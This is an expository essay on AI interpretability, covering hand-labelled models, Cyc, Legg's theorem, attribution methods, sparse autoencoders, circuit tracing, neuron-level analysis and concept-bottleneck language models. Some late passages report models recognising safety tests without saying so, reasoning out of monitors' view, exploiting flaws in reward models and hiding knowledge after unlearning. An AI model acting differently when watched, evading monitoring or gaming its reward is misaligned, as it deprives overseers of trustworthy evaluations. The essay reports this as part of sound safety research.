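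### Names that the mathematics does not use

John Wentworth argued in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* (2022) that many models look readable only because someone has put names on their parts. His example is a textbook network of causes and effects. The season affects whether it rains and whether the sprinkler runs, either of these makes the sidewalk wet, and a wet sidewalk may be slippery. With some invented numbers, the network looks like this, first with names and then with random strings in their place:

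| With names | Without names |
|---|---|
| In summer, the sprinkler runs on 50% of days | When K4 is 2, R9 is on 50% of the time |
| In summer, it rains on 20% of days | When K4 is 2, B7 is on 20% of the time |
| The sidewalk is wet if either happens | M3 is on if R9 or B7 is on |
| A wet sidewalk is slippery 70% of the time | When M3 is on, T5 is on 70% of the time |

If rain and the sprinkler are independent, the sidewalk stays dry on 0.5 × 0.8 = 40% of summer days. It is wet on the other 60%, and slippery on 0.7 × 60% = 42%. By the same calculation, T5 is on 42% of the time when K4 is 2, but a person who saw only the second column wouldn't know what that meant. Wentworth points out that the same network could also describe how room temperature and exercise affect a person's sleep, and how sleep affects the next day's work.

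For Wentworth, interpreting a model means finding out what its parts correspond to in the world, and their names don't establish that. A part called "tree" might respond to anything green. Names can also go out of date. Suppose a lender that records a payment as missed after thirty days buys a competitor that does so after one. The loan tree's "Missed a payment?" question stays the same, but it now means something else for half the applicants. Wentworth extends the argument to large handwritten programs, where many bugs arise because a variable no longer holds what its name suggests. He thinks the problem is much worse in a learned system of the same size.

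Several readers replied that names often carry real information. In a small model, people choose what each column records and how to measure it. A calendar can supply the season, and a sensor on the valve can show whether the sprinkler is running. An engineer who doubts the name can check the sensor. This is a good defence of Rudin's loan and parole models, whose parts are mostly measured columns. It helps much less with a general AI, which would need enormous numbers of intermediate ideas that no sensor records. Another reader observed that nobody has time to write a billion labels. Software might write them, but someone would still have to check them.

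The nameless network is still partly readable. A reader can see that K4 affects T5 only through M3, so if M3 stays the same, changing K4 makes no difference to T5, whatever the strings stand for.

### Facts that people write and facts that a system learns

In a comment on Wyeth's *Glass box learners want to be black box*, Steven Byrnes argues that a general AI would be hard to read whether or not people wrote facts such as "tires are usually black" into its code. If they did, they would also have to cover muddy tires, tires that were never black, and everything else in a complicated world, until the code was too long to understand. If they didn't, the code would need a learning algorithm to find the facts by itself. That algorithm could be short and clear but still produce a model that is hard to read, as happened with GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters.

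Storing the learned facts in a different format would not make them much easier to read. Byrnes imagines a network like the sprinkler example but with 175 billion unlabelled arrows, where a typical entry might link node 484,280,985 to node 687,664,334 with a weight of 0.034. A network small enough to read could not hold enough knowledge for a human-level system. The average adult knows about 20,000 words, so a network with 175,000 numbers would have fewer than nine per word for all its stored information about that word.

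Douglas Lenat started the Cyc project in 1984 to give a computer common sense, using facts written by hand as statements in formal logic. Lenat (1995) reported in *CYC* that the staff had written about a million of these statements, covering roughly 100,000 concepts, after a person-century of work. This works out to five statements an hour, at 2,000 working hours a year. Yuxi Liu's *Obituary for Cyc* (2025) puts the eventual total at about 30 million statements, after 2,000 person-years and $200 million.

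This labour was meant to produce a system that could explain its reasoning, according to *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023). If Cyc knows that countries have borders and that Andorra is a country, it can conclude that Andorra has borders. A user can ask why, then ask why again about each reason, until the answers reach basic facts. The system can also show where each fact came from. But most of what people know has exceptions, so a program has to be able to withdraw its conclusions. Lenat and Marcus point out that even the rule that everyone has a mother older than themselves must have an exception, or there would already have been infinitely many people.

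Formal logic also involves a trade-off between precision and speed. "Every Swede has a king" and "Every Swede has a mother" look alike, but all Swedes share one king, not one mother. Reasoning is far too slow in a logic that can express everything English can, so most projects use a simpler one that loses some distinctions. Lenat and Marcus write that Cyc overcame this problem and could reason in real time, but they still think a trustworthy general AI would have to combine this approach with language models.

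Lenat expected that Cyc, once it knew enough, would begin to learn by reading and running its own experiments. Liu concluded that this never happened, and found no evidence that Cyc's supposed intelligence gave its owner any advantage over companies selling ordinary data services. Cyc's history is strong evidence against building a general AI by writing down its knowledge by hand, but weak evidence that such knowledge would be unreadable, because each statement was simple enough for a person to write. Language models could now write statements much faster than Lenat's staff did, but that would give people more to read.

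### Legg's theorem about simple predictors

Some people hope to avoid all this by finding a short, elegant program that predicts well in general. In 2006 the computer scientist Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, proved a limit on such programs in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* The theorem concerns endless sequences of 0s and 1s that a computer program can generate. The complexity of a sequence is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that generates it. A predictor sees the digits so far and predicts the next one, and it has learned the sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. A predictor's complexity is the length of the shortest program that makes the same predictions.

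Legg proved that a predictor that can learn every sequence with complexity up to n must itself have a complexity of at least about n. More exactly, it must exceed n − c, where c is a constant that does not depend on n or on the predictor. The proof is short:

1. Take any predictor, ask it for the first digit, and write down the opposite.
2. Show it that digit, ask for the next one, and again write down the opposite. Continue for ever, so that the predictor is wrong every time.
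3. A program can generate this sequence by running the predictor and reversing each answer, so the program is only slightly longer than the predictor.
4. Every predictor therefore fails on some sequence that is hardly more complex than itself. A predictor that learns all sequences up to complexity n cannot be much simpler than n.

One simple predictor guesses 0 first and then repeats the last digit it saw. If each digit is the opposite of its guess, the sequence is 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, a very simple pattern that the predictor always gets wrong. A longer program could learn that pattern but would fail on another. If a predictor takes 1,000 bits and the code for reversing its answers takes 50, the predictor fails on some sequence with a complexity of at most 1,050. Adding randomness to the predictor doesn't solve the problem, because the program generating the sequence can estimate which digit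 the predictor is less likely to choose and write that one.

The theorem applies only to predictors that can learn *every* sequence up to some complexity, so it does not show that a capable AI must be unreadable, though people sometimes read it that way. A simple predictor can still learn some complex sequences. For example, one that always guesses 0 can learn a sequence that starts with a million random digits and then continues with only zeros. A useful AI needs to learn the patterns that occur in the world, which may be a small subset that a simpler predictor can learn.

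A complex predictor can also have a short, clear procedure. Legg describes one that runs every program of up to n bits side by side and predicts the next digit by copying one that has matched the digits so far. Some programs get stuck and never produce another digit, so the predictor needs to know how many will keep producing digits forever. Almost all its complexity lies in that number. For n = 1,000, the number takes about 1,000 bits, or 300 decimal digits, which would fit in a few lines of print. Anyone could read the procedure, but no one has a general method for calculating the number.

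The sequences that require complex predictors are also practically impossible to compute. Legg shows that one short program can learn every sequence whose nth digit takes fewer than 2ⁿ steps to generate, which allows about 10³⁰ steps for the hundredth digit. But this program tries out an astronomical number of others and would never finish in practice. The proof still works if the measure of complexity includes computing time, since reversing a digit takes almost no time. Some researchers set a more modest goal. *Universal Individual-Sequence Prediction with a Primitive-Recursive Superpredictor* (2026) concerns rules that do as well in the long run as the best predictor in a chosen class.

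Cole Wyeth applies Legg's theorem to language models. Wyeth notes that the program that trains a language model is fairly simple, but people use the trained model, which can pick up new patterns from the text a user gives it. If the predictor is the trained model, then the trained model has to be complicated. This reading is plausible, but the theorem doesn't prove it, because no language model can learn every sequence up to a high complexity. Legg's measure also leaves out whatever a predictor learns from the digits it has seen. A short program that filled a huge memory with unreadable notes would still count as simple, so the theorem doesn't address Byrnes's worry about learned facts.

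Wyeth also argues that if understanding the world is a kind of compression, a system that understands it extremely well may look like random noise from the outside. A perfectly compressed file looks like noise because any pattern in it could be used to make it shorter. But engineers don't have to store knowledge in its shortest form. They routinely make programs longer than necessary so that colleagues can read them, and they could make a general AI somewhat larger than necessary for the same reason.

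### What people gain from a known structure

Some readers of Wentworth's essay agreed that a billion unlabelled nodes would be hard to interpret, but still preferred them to a neural network because a network of causes comes with a known inference procedure. That procedure works out probabilities only by combining local ones, while a trained neural network could be carrying out almost any calculation. Discovering that a neural network was doing this kind of inference on a huge hidden network of causes would be a major advance, even if researchers couldn't say what the causes were. People who build the network of causes directly already know what kind of inference it does.

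As in the sprinkler example, an engineer who wanted to keep a customer's religion from influencing a loan could check whether any chain of arrows leads from religion to the loan decision, without understanding the nodes between them. She would still need to know which nodes stood for religion and the loan decision, and to find any others that indicated religion indirectly, such as one that tracked a person's neighbourhood. The structure reduces the number of labels people have to trust, but they still need some.

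A readable format may also need fewer parts for the same job. Byrnes, who thinks Wentworth's title goes too far, compares a model with 5 unlabelled parameters to a neural network with 5,000. The smaller one is easier to interpret. With a trillion and a quadrillion parameters, the first model is still a thousand times smaller, but neither is readable. At one parameter a second, the first pair would take 5 seconds and 83 minutes to read, and the second about 32,000 years and 32 million years. Byrnes therefore thinks probabilistic models are better than neural networks but still expects serious problems interpreting them at the scale of general AI.

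A researcher who works on probabilistic programming was more hopeful, and gave examples of large models that people built and can understand. They include the Unity game engine, which simulates physical objects, Pixar's RenderMan, which calculates how light forms an image, and GLEAMviz, which simulates epidemics. No one person needs to know all of such a program. Suppose one part of an epidemic simulator calculates daily new infections in a town of 10,000, where 100 people are ill and everyone else can catch the disease. Each ill person would infect 0.3 others a day if nobody else were immune or already ill. The part should return 0.3 × 100 × 9,900/10,000, or about 30 new cases that day. An epidemiologist can check that figure without reading the part that handles travel between towns.

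These programs are good evidence that size alone does not make a system unreadable. But the people who wrote them already knew a lot about optics, mechanics or disease, and divided the work into parts that made sense to them. Byrnes doubts that a program found by automatic search, covering everything from tires to mathematics, would be divided so clearly. It might be a billion times more complicated than today's examples. It would also need names for the hunches that guide a great physicist or speechwriter, and many of those may not have any. The probabilistic programmer conceded that automatic methods were only beginning to match people's ability to write such models.

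Another reader pointed out that the important difference may be how people develop the parts. If engineers define a job for each part, then build and test the part for it, they have some reason to expect that the part does that job. But if training adjusts all the parts together to improve the final answer, a part called "weather" may gradually come to do other jobs too. Training the parts together usually produces better performance, so engineers who want the parts to keep their meanings may have to accept a less capable system.

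### Reading everything, reading one part and proving a property

Nobody could read all of a general AI, even if every line were clear. Reading Cyc's 30 million statements at ten seconds each would take one person about 42 working years, and that person would still have to work out what the statements implied together. The statements form about 450 trillion pairs, and a dangerous conclusion could depend on many more than two statements.

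Reading any chosen part of such a system is much more realistic than reading all of it. A person could follow the chain of reasons behind one answer from Cyc, just as an applicant can follow her own path through a huge decision tree. This is enough for a customer who wants to dispute a decision, or an engineer who already knows which answer was wrong. It doesn't let anyone predict how the system will behave in a new situation.

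Inspectors could also read parts at random, which works well for finding common faults but badly for finding sabotage. If 1% of Cyc's statements were wrong, someone who carefully read 1,000 of them would almost certainly find some of the mistakes. But if someone had hidden a single malicious statement among the 30 million, the chance of finding it in a sample of that size would be 1 in 30,000.

A proof is better than a sample for ruling out a rare but disastrous fault because it covers every case, and Leahy's security argument depends on systems that allow such proofs. But Legg also showed that in any consistent system of axioms that can express the question, there is some complexity beyond which nobody can prove that a particular predictor learns every sequence. If such proofs existed, a short program could search through all possible proofs, find one and print the predictor it described.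 The predictor would then have a short description, which contradicts the earlier theorem. Legg estimates that the limit is around 1,000 bits for reasonable choices of axioms and computer. This rules out proving that a system is extremely good at prediction in general, but people can still prove narrower properties, such as that no approved loan exceeds the legal limit.

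## How well can a trained network be explained?

Nobody could read all of a general AI, so the case for keeping large networks depends on explanations that are true even though they cover only part of a network. The first popular methods measured how a network's answers changed with the input, without looking inside it. More recently, researchers have tried to find out what the internal calculations mean.

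### Scores for each input

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, explains one decision by running the model on many altered copies of the case. For a refused borrower, it varies her income, debts and other facts, and records the model's output for each copy. It then fits a weighted sum of these facts to the outputs, counting the copies closest to her real case most heavily, and gives the weights as the explanation.

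SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, divides a prediction among the inputs. Suppose a model gives the average applicant a 20% risk of default and gives this applicant 50%. With only her debts filled in, the prediction would be 30%, and with only her income filled in, it would be 24%. SHAP averages over the orders in which someone could fill in the facts:

- Debts first: debts add 10 points, then income adds 20.
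- Income first: income adds 4 points, then debts add 26.
- Average: debts add 18 points and income adds 12, which together make up the full 30.

A saliency map does a similar job for photographs. It calculates how much a slight change to each pixel would alter the network's score for "dog", and shows the most influential pixels as the brightest.

These methods became very popular, but their explanations can look plausible without reflecting how the network works. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested saliency maps by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer. A network with random weights can't recognise anything, so its maps should look completely different. Some methods' maps did change, but others, including those from guided backpropagation, barely did. The maps that barely changed mostly traced the edges in the photograph, so a map for a photograph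 of a dog could look convincing because it outlined the dog.

In 2024 Blair Bilodeau and colleagues proved a limit on scoring methods that, like SHAP, meet two conditions. The scores must add up to the difference between the prediction and a baseline, and the scores for the sum of two models must be the sum of their separate scores. If the models can be flexible enough, such scores may be no better than guessing at answering some ordinary questions. Suppose a model uses only income, and predicts a 20% risk at the baseline income of 40,000 and a 30% risk at an applicant's income of 30,000. Under the first condition, income must get a score of 10 points. But the predicted risk could be rising or falling with income at 30,000, so the applicant can't tell from the score whether earning 1,000 more would lower her risk. The lender could find out by running the model again with the higher income,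 and Bilodeau and colleagues recommend direct tests of this kind.

Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, trace such problems to explaining a model through approximations rather than its own computation, which is also Rudin's complaint. They find that experiments on a network's internal parts explain single answers more faithfully, but that people struggle to combine the details into an explanation of the whole network.

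### Why one neuron seems to have several meanings

A language model contains layers of units like those in the loan network. These units are called neurons, and the number each one outputs is its activation. Amodei recalls that a few neurons in Anthropic's early language models had clear meanings, but the vast majority were "an incoherent pastiche of many different words and concepts". Researchers attributed this to superposition, in which a model stores concepts in overlapping combinations of neurons.

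Two neurons could represent three concepts. Suppose legal language activates only the first neuron, boats only the second, and cooking both in the ratio 3:4. A person watching the first neuron would see it respond to both law and cooking. The network can still distinguish the concepts as long as few texts involve all of them at once.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to undo this mixing. It converts the activations into a much longer list of features, most of which are zero, and then rebuilds the activations from the list. Training penalises errors in the rebuilt activations and, in a common version, the total strength of the features. Suppose the two neurons have activations of 3 and 4, and each unit of the cooking feature adds 0.6 to the first neuron and 0.8 to the second. Two lists rebuild the activations exactly:

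- Law at 3 and boats at 4: total strength 7
- Cooking at 5: total strength 5

The penalty favours the second list, which is correct if the text is a recipe. The autoencoder learns which combinations keep recurring, without being given concepts such as cooking in advance. People or other AI models then name the features by looking at the texts that activate them.

Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model. One represented literal or figurative hesitation, and another represented genres of music that express discontent. When researchers strengthened a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations, so the feature affected what it wrote. But Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts, in which case 30 million would be at most 3% of them. Sensible-looking features are also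 weak evidence by themselves, because autoencoders can produce features that score well on common measures even when the network's weights are random. Adebayo found the same problem in saliency maps.

### How an attribution graph traces an answer

A list of features shows which concepts are active, but not how the network gets from one to the next. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, introduced a method for following the steps behind one answer:

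1. The researchers train a replacement for the network's layers of neurons. It uses features like those of a sparse autoencoder, but it imitates what the layers calculate instead of only describing their activations. The replacement for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features.
2. They run a prompt and measure where the replacement differs from the original. They add these differences back as "error nodes", which nobody can interpret, so that the corrected version gives exactly the original output. They also copy the network's attention, which determines how information moves between words, and hold it fixed.
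3. Each feature's input is now a simple sum. They draw an arrow for each contribution, which equals the strength of the earlier feature times a weight.
4. They delete the nodes and arrows that affect the answer least, then group similar features by hand and name the groups.

For example, a feature that promotes the word "Austin" might receive 4 × 0.5 = 2.0 from a "Texas" feature, 3 × 0.6 = 1.8 from a feature for naming a capital, and 0.7 from error nodes. Its total input would be 4.5, of which the researchers could explain 3.8.

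### From Dallas to Austin

The best-known case comes from Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the text "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completed with "Austin". The model might have memorised a similar sentence, or it might have worked out the state first. The simplified graph shows two steps:

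```
Dallas  -> Texas         \
                           -> say "Austin" -> Austin
capital -> say a capital /
```

The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers also tested the real one. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened and the features for naming a capital hardly changed. The model then named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model wrote something that was not a capital.

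The researchers also ran the prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and recorded which features represented California. When they returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and switched on the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that the model represents the state as an intermediate step, because a memorised link between Dallas and Austin would not produce the capital of California. The graph also contained direct connections from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model used a shortcut as well as the two steps.

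*ADAG* (2026) reports that another team found very similar steps in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model, so the result is not limited to one company's model. People had interpreted those graphs by hand. *ADAG* automates this by grouping the features and writing descriptions of the groups.

Some graphs show steps that a person would be unlikely to guess from the output. Given a first line that ended in "grab it", Haiku completed the rhyming couplet with a line that ended in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the second line began. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a different line that ended naturally in "habit". They found such planning in about half of the poems they examined.

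### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues gained satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose the published cases from these successes. They say that even in those cases, the graphs capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

Ameisen and colleagues found that their largest replacement for a small 18-layer model, run without error nodes, chose the same next word as the original in 50% of tests. The tests were harder than ordinary text because they left out words that the original predicted with more than 80% confidence. The average error in reproducing the output of the neuron layers was 11.5% for the small model's replacement and 21.7% for Haiku's. When the researchers changed a feature, the corrected replacement and the real model responded fairly similarly one layer later, but the differences grew with every further layer.

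A graph that people can read also explains less. The researchers simplified the graph for one prompt about an acronym to different degrees. They scored each version by how much of the input to the most important nodes it still accounted for:

| Nodes left in the graph | Completeness |
|---|---|
| 236 | 87% |
| 137 | 83% |
| 55 | 70% |
| 27 | 58% |

The small graph is about as long as a readable decision tree, but it leaves out a large part of the network's computation, whereas the path through a tree shows the whole computation for a given input.

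Holding attention fixed causes a different problem. For example, a model should continue the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph would show only that the model predicts "Sally" because the word appeared earlier. A simple model finds the word by looking for what followed "Aunt" last time, but the graph omits that step. Ameisen and colleagues found many prompts for which this made their graphs "essentially useless".

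### Google DeepMind's negative results

A method that produces interesting examples can still be less useful than a simpler one. In March 2025 Lewis Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a test of whether sparse autoencoders helped to detect harmful requests, including kinds that were absent from the training examples. They compared detectors built from autoencoder features with a linear probe, a weighted sum of the model's internal activations fitted to labelled examples. The probe was nearly perfect, and the feature detectors did worse on the unfamiliar requests. Training the autoencoders on chat data closed only about half of the gap. The team then made research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

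The probe has an advantage because it can use anything in the activations, while the features leave out whatever the autoencoder fails to rebuild. This was only one task, and features may still be useful for discovering something nobody thought to look for. A probe needs labelled examples of what it detects, and it shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it. Still, the result is strong evidence against assuming that a more interpretable tool will also be a better detector.

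### Neurons that may have been readable all along

By late 2026, some researchers thought the field had given up on individual neurons too early. Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire had helped produce the original evidence that these neurons were too mixed to interpret. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argues that this evidence was misread.

In a famous example, a car feature in an image network seemed to spread into several unrelated dog neurons. Researchers thought the network was storing the feature there so that later neurons could recover it. Cammarata writes that no later neuron uses that combination, and knows of no other published circuit of this form. Almost none of the neurons in the network's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99–100% were after ordinary improvements to the design, with the same training data and model size.

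Cammarata thinks many neurons that seem to have unrelated meanings developed through small, sensible steps. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". In Qwen3-32B, an open language model, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main job, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and researchers do not yet understand 2–4%. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started rated about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. The estimates depend on what counts as one job and how weak an activation has to be before researchers ignore it. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis.

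In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, reached a compatible result with a different method, examining what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B responds to both a password-cracking tool and the fourth Gospel. Its output shows the connection, since it promotes the word "John" in both cases, for John the Ripper and the apostle. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They also found that changing a fact usually requires changing many neurons, though most of those neurons represent something related to the fact.

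In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that researchers could trace a model's answer with about as few neurons as autoencoder features. This conflicts with the results of Ameisen and colleagues, whose learned features did much better than neurons on every measure. The two teams used different models and methods, so the choice between neurons and features is still open. If neurons are good enough, researchers can study the network directly and avoid the errors that a replacement model introduces.

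*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), Goodfire's companion paper, tests how precisely neurons can be described. AI agents wrote a description of each neuron, and another model used it to distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text. The model was right 95% of the time. That is impressive, but a monitor would need to be more accurate, because most neurons are inactive most of the time. Suppose a neuron is active in 100 of 100,000 passages, and a monitor using its description misclassifies 5% of each kind. The monitor would correctly flag 95 passages and wrongly flag 4,995.

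Tigges and colleagues also switched off the weakest 92.2% of activations in the parts of the model they studied, which raised its prediction loss by only 2.9%. That left 320 active neurons in each layer for each word. A forty-layer model would have 12,800, and a person who spent ten seconds on each neuron's description would need about 36 hours for a single word. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the test on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% increase in loss. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but more of them in total. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many per word as the smallest. Even if every neuron were clear, the number of neurons would still make a network hard to read.

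Another reply, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), returns to why researchers wanted to understand networks in the first place. They hoped to predict harmful behaviour in untested situations, where a description that works on ordinary text may fail.

### Judging the work by use or by understanding

The two best-known company teams no longer treat fully explaining a network as their main goal. In December 2025, Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that they had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to "pragmatic interpretability". They now choose a problem that matters for making advanced AI safe and measure whether their methods help with it.

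Nanda's talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* opens with an example from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misbehaviour in certain safety tests, but it had recognised that they were tests. If researchers can find and suppress the internal signs of this recognition, they can check whether the model still behaves well, without needing to understand the rest of the network.

Anthropic's team described a similar change a year later in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). The team now concentrates on work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models have begun to misbehave in serious ways, including cyberattacks on real people and systems, and investigators need to know why. Lindsey also worries that reading a model's written reasoning will catch fewer problems, because newer models can do more of their reasoning without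 writing it down. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Lindsey attributes the change to urgency and does not present it as proof that full understanding is impossible.

Some of the new tools are useful without explaining any mechanism. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that trains one language model to describe another model's activations in ordinary sentences, and a second to rebuild the activations from the description. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions showed that the model had sometimes recognised that it was being tested without saying so. The researchers had to confirm these findings by other methods,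 because the training rewards descriptions that help rebuild the activations and does not directly reward true ones.

Critics of the pragmatic approach fear that it will discourage research whose benefits take longer to appear. Researchers who study a network's internals do a lot of extra work, but their methods are judged by the same score as simpler ones that ignore the internals. If only the score counts, a discovery about how the model reasons may seem worthless. Defenders can answer that researchers easily fool themselves without such a score, as many did with saliency maps.

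A practical test is the right way to check a claim that a tool is useful. But such a test needs a known answer, so it mostly measures whether the tool finds problems that researchers planted or already suspected, and it cannot show how many others the tool missed. There is also good reason to keep exploring without a fixed target because, as Lindsey and colleagues argued in 2025, guessing the right hypothesis is often harder than testing it.

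### Finding a cause, changing a behaviour and ruling one out

Researchers can now find at least part of the cause of some behaviours. Lindsey and colleagues studied a model that other researchers had trained to exploit supposed flaws in the programs that score answers during training. One supposed flaw was a preference for recipes with chocolate. Asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, the model answered "Chocolate". The graph showed only a weak path to this answer from features representing the scoring flaws. Stronger paths ran from features for herbs and other ordinary ingredients, which suggests that training had also built in a direct habit of mentioning chocolate. But suppressing the weak path changed the answer to "vegetables", so either the weak path or the stronger ones alone would give a true but incomplete explanation.

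Researchers can also change a model's behaviour by changing its internals, as they did with the Golden Gate Bridge. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap found that steering models with individual neurons worked about as well as methods that require extra training. It is harder to show that a change has removed the cause of a behaviour. Shone and Dunlap also studied "unlearning" methods, which are meant to make a model forget dangerous information about cyberattacks. Most of the methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. Someone who only asked the model questions could mistake this for forgetting, so it helps to examine the network's internals.

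Ruling out a behaviour is much harder than demonstrating it with one example, because no number of harmless examples shows that a model will never deceive. An attribution graph covers only one prompt. Lindsey and colleagues wrote in 2025 that finding nothing with their methods would be only modest evidence that a model was safe. If a search caught only 25% of deceptive models, instead of the 80% in the earlier example of a scan, the chance that a model was deceptive would fall only from 10% to 7.7% after it passed.

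More readable neurons should make researchers more likely to find such a tendency, but researchers cannot yet rule it out. In a model with a million neurons, each with a positive and a negative role, the 2–4% that Cammarata leaves unexplained would be 40,000 to 80,000 roles. A dangerous behaviour could depend on a few of those, or on an unusual combination of neurons that researchers understand individually.

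## Language models trained to expose their concepts

Some researchers train a network to make its predictions through concepts that people have already named, instead of searching for its concepts after training. Others set most of the network's weights to zero so that there is less to explain.

### Predicting through named concepts

Koh and colleagues introduced the concept bottleneck in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020). One network scores the input on each concept in a fixed list, and a second, usually simpler model predicts the answer from those scores alone. To grade arthritis from a knee X-ray, for example, the network might score bone spurs and joint narrowing, and the second model would turn those scores into a grade. If the network misses a bone spur, a doctor can correct that score and recalculate the grade. According to *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), correcting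 one score in the standard design leaves the scores for related concepts unchanged.

The training examples need labels for the concepts as well as the answers, and training minimises two errors together:

total loss = answer loss + λ × concept loss

The setting λ determines how much the concept loss counts towards the total loss. Suppose a change to the weights would lower the answer loss by 0.10 and raise the concept loss by 0.06. If λ is 1, the total falls by 0.04, so training tends to make the change. If λ is 2, the total rises by 0.02, so training tends to avoid it.

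Developers can also train the two parts separately, fitting the simpler model to the true concept labels. Separate training keeps the concepts closest to their human meanings but tends to give less accurate answers, according to *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025). When Koh and colleagues tested bottlenecks on photographs of birds, those trained separately misidentified 24.0% of the birds, and those trained jointly misidentified 19.9%.

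### How a concept score can carry hidden information

Joint training can adjust the concept scores to improve the answer, so that a score carries information beyond the concept it is named for. This fault is called leakage. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) describes an experiment in which a model had to decide whether a handwritten digit was odd or even from just two concepts, "is a 3" and "is a 4". With true yes-or-no answers, the model would have to guess on the other eight digits, so it could be right only 60% of the time if all ten were equally common. But if scores can fall between 0 and 1, the network that produces them might give "is a 4" a score of 0.1 for the even digits other than 4 and a score of 0 for every odd digit. A person would conclude from either score that the digit was probably not a 4, but the model could use the difference to tell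 odd from even perfectly.

*CBM-Bench* (2026) measures leakage by how much more information a predicted concept gives about the answer than the true concept does. Knowing whether a digit is a 4 removes about 11% of the uncertainty about whether it is odd or even. The predicted score in this example removes all of it, so its leakage is 0.89.

A low leakage score does not guarantee a good explanation, though, because a model's concepts can be accurate without affecting its answers. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), a standard bottleneck had an average leakage of 0.052, while a design called ECBM had only 0.002. ECBM scored lower because it predicts the answer from the image instead of from its concepts.

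A fixed list of concepts also leaves things out, so some designers let extra information go around the bottleneck. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) warns that closing such a bypass can make a model much less accurate. The problem is especially serious for language models, because no list covers everything people write about.

### Labelling a trillion words

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* describes the most ambitious attempt so far, Steerling-8B, a model from the company Guide Labs with about 8 billion parameters. Guide Labs has a commercial interest in the results because it offers the model through a product called Clarity, but it has also released the weights for others to test.

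To train the model, the researchers needed text labelled with concepts, which they produced in three stages:

1. They split 6.6 million documents into 44 million short passages. A language model wrote tags for each passage, usually 10 to 15, covering matters such as topic, purpose and tone.
2. They grouped the 14 million different tags into 80,000 clusters and dropped about 17,000 that mixed unrelated ideas. A language model named the rest, and the researchers merged near-duplicates. With some extra labels for tone and other properties, the final list had 33,732 concepts.
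3. They trained a smaller model on these examples and used it to label the whole training text, about 11 billion passages.

Machine-made names might sound sensible without meaning much, so the researchers tested the concepts and their names with people. Nine participants reviewed 100 concepts in total, seeing only the words most characteristic of each concept's passages. In 55% of their responses, they judged that the words formed a recognisable concept, and in 17% they called the words incoherent or noisy. Eight people then rated possible names for 34 of the concepts on a scale from 1 to 5, without knowing the source of each name. The language model's names averaged 3.98 and names written by people averaged 3.50. Names taken from similar but wrong concepts averaged 2.72 or 2.08.

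The machine's names for concepts were therefore at least as good as people's. But the comparison covered only about one concept in a thousand, and because it tested the names against the training text, it could not show whether the finished network uses a concept as its name suggests.

### Why the parts add up exactly

Most language models write from left to right, but Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model, which starts with a block of 64 blanks and fills them in one at a time, starting with the ones it can predict with the most confidence. Because the network was trained on text with blanks, researchers can blank out a word in the prompt to measure the word's influence without giving the network an unfamiliar kind of input.

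For each blank, the network's 32 layers produce a list of 4,096 numbers called the hidden state. An ordinary model uses this list to score every word that could fill the blank. Steerling first splits it into three parts:

hidden state = named concepts + unnamed concepts + residual

Each concept has its own list of numbers, which the model multiplies by how strongly it detects that concept. The model has 33,732 named concepts and 101,196 unnamed ones, which training can use for anything the named ones do not cover. In the final version, at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts are active at once, and the residual is whatever these leave unexplained.

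In an invented example with two numbers instead of 4,096, the model scores the word "court" by multiplying the first number by 1 and the second by 0.5, then adding the results.

| Part | Calculation | Result | Added to the score for "court" |
|---|---|---|---|
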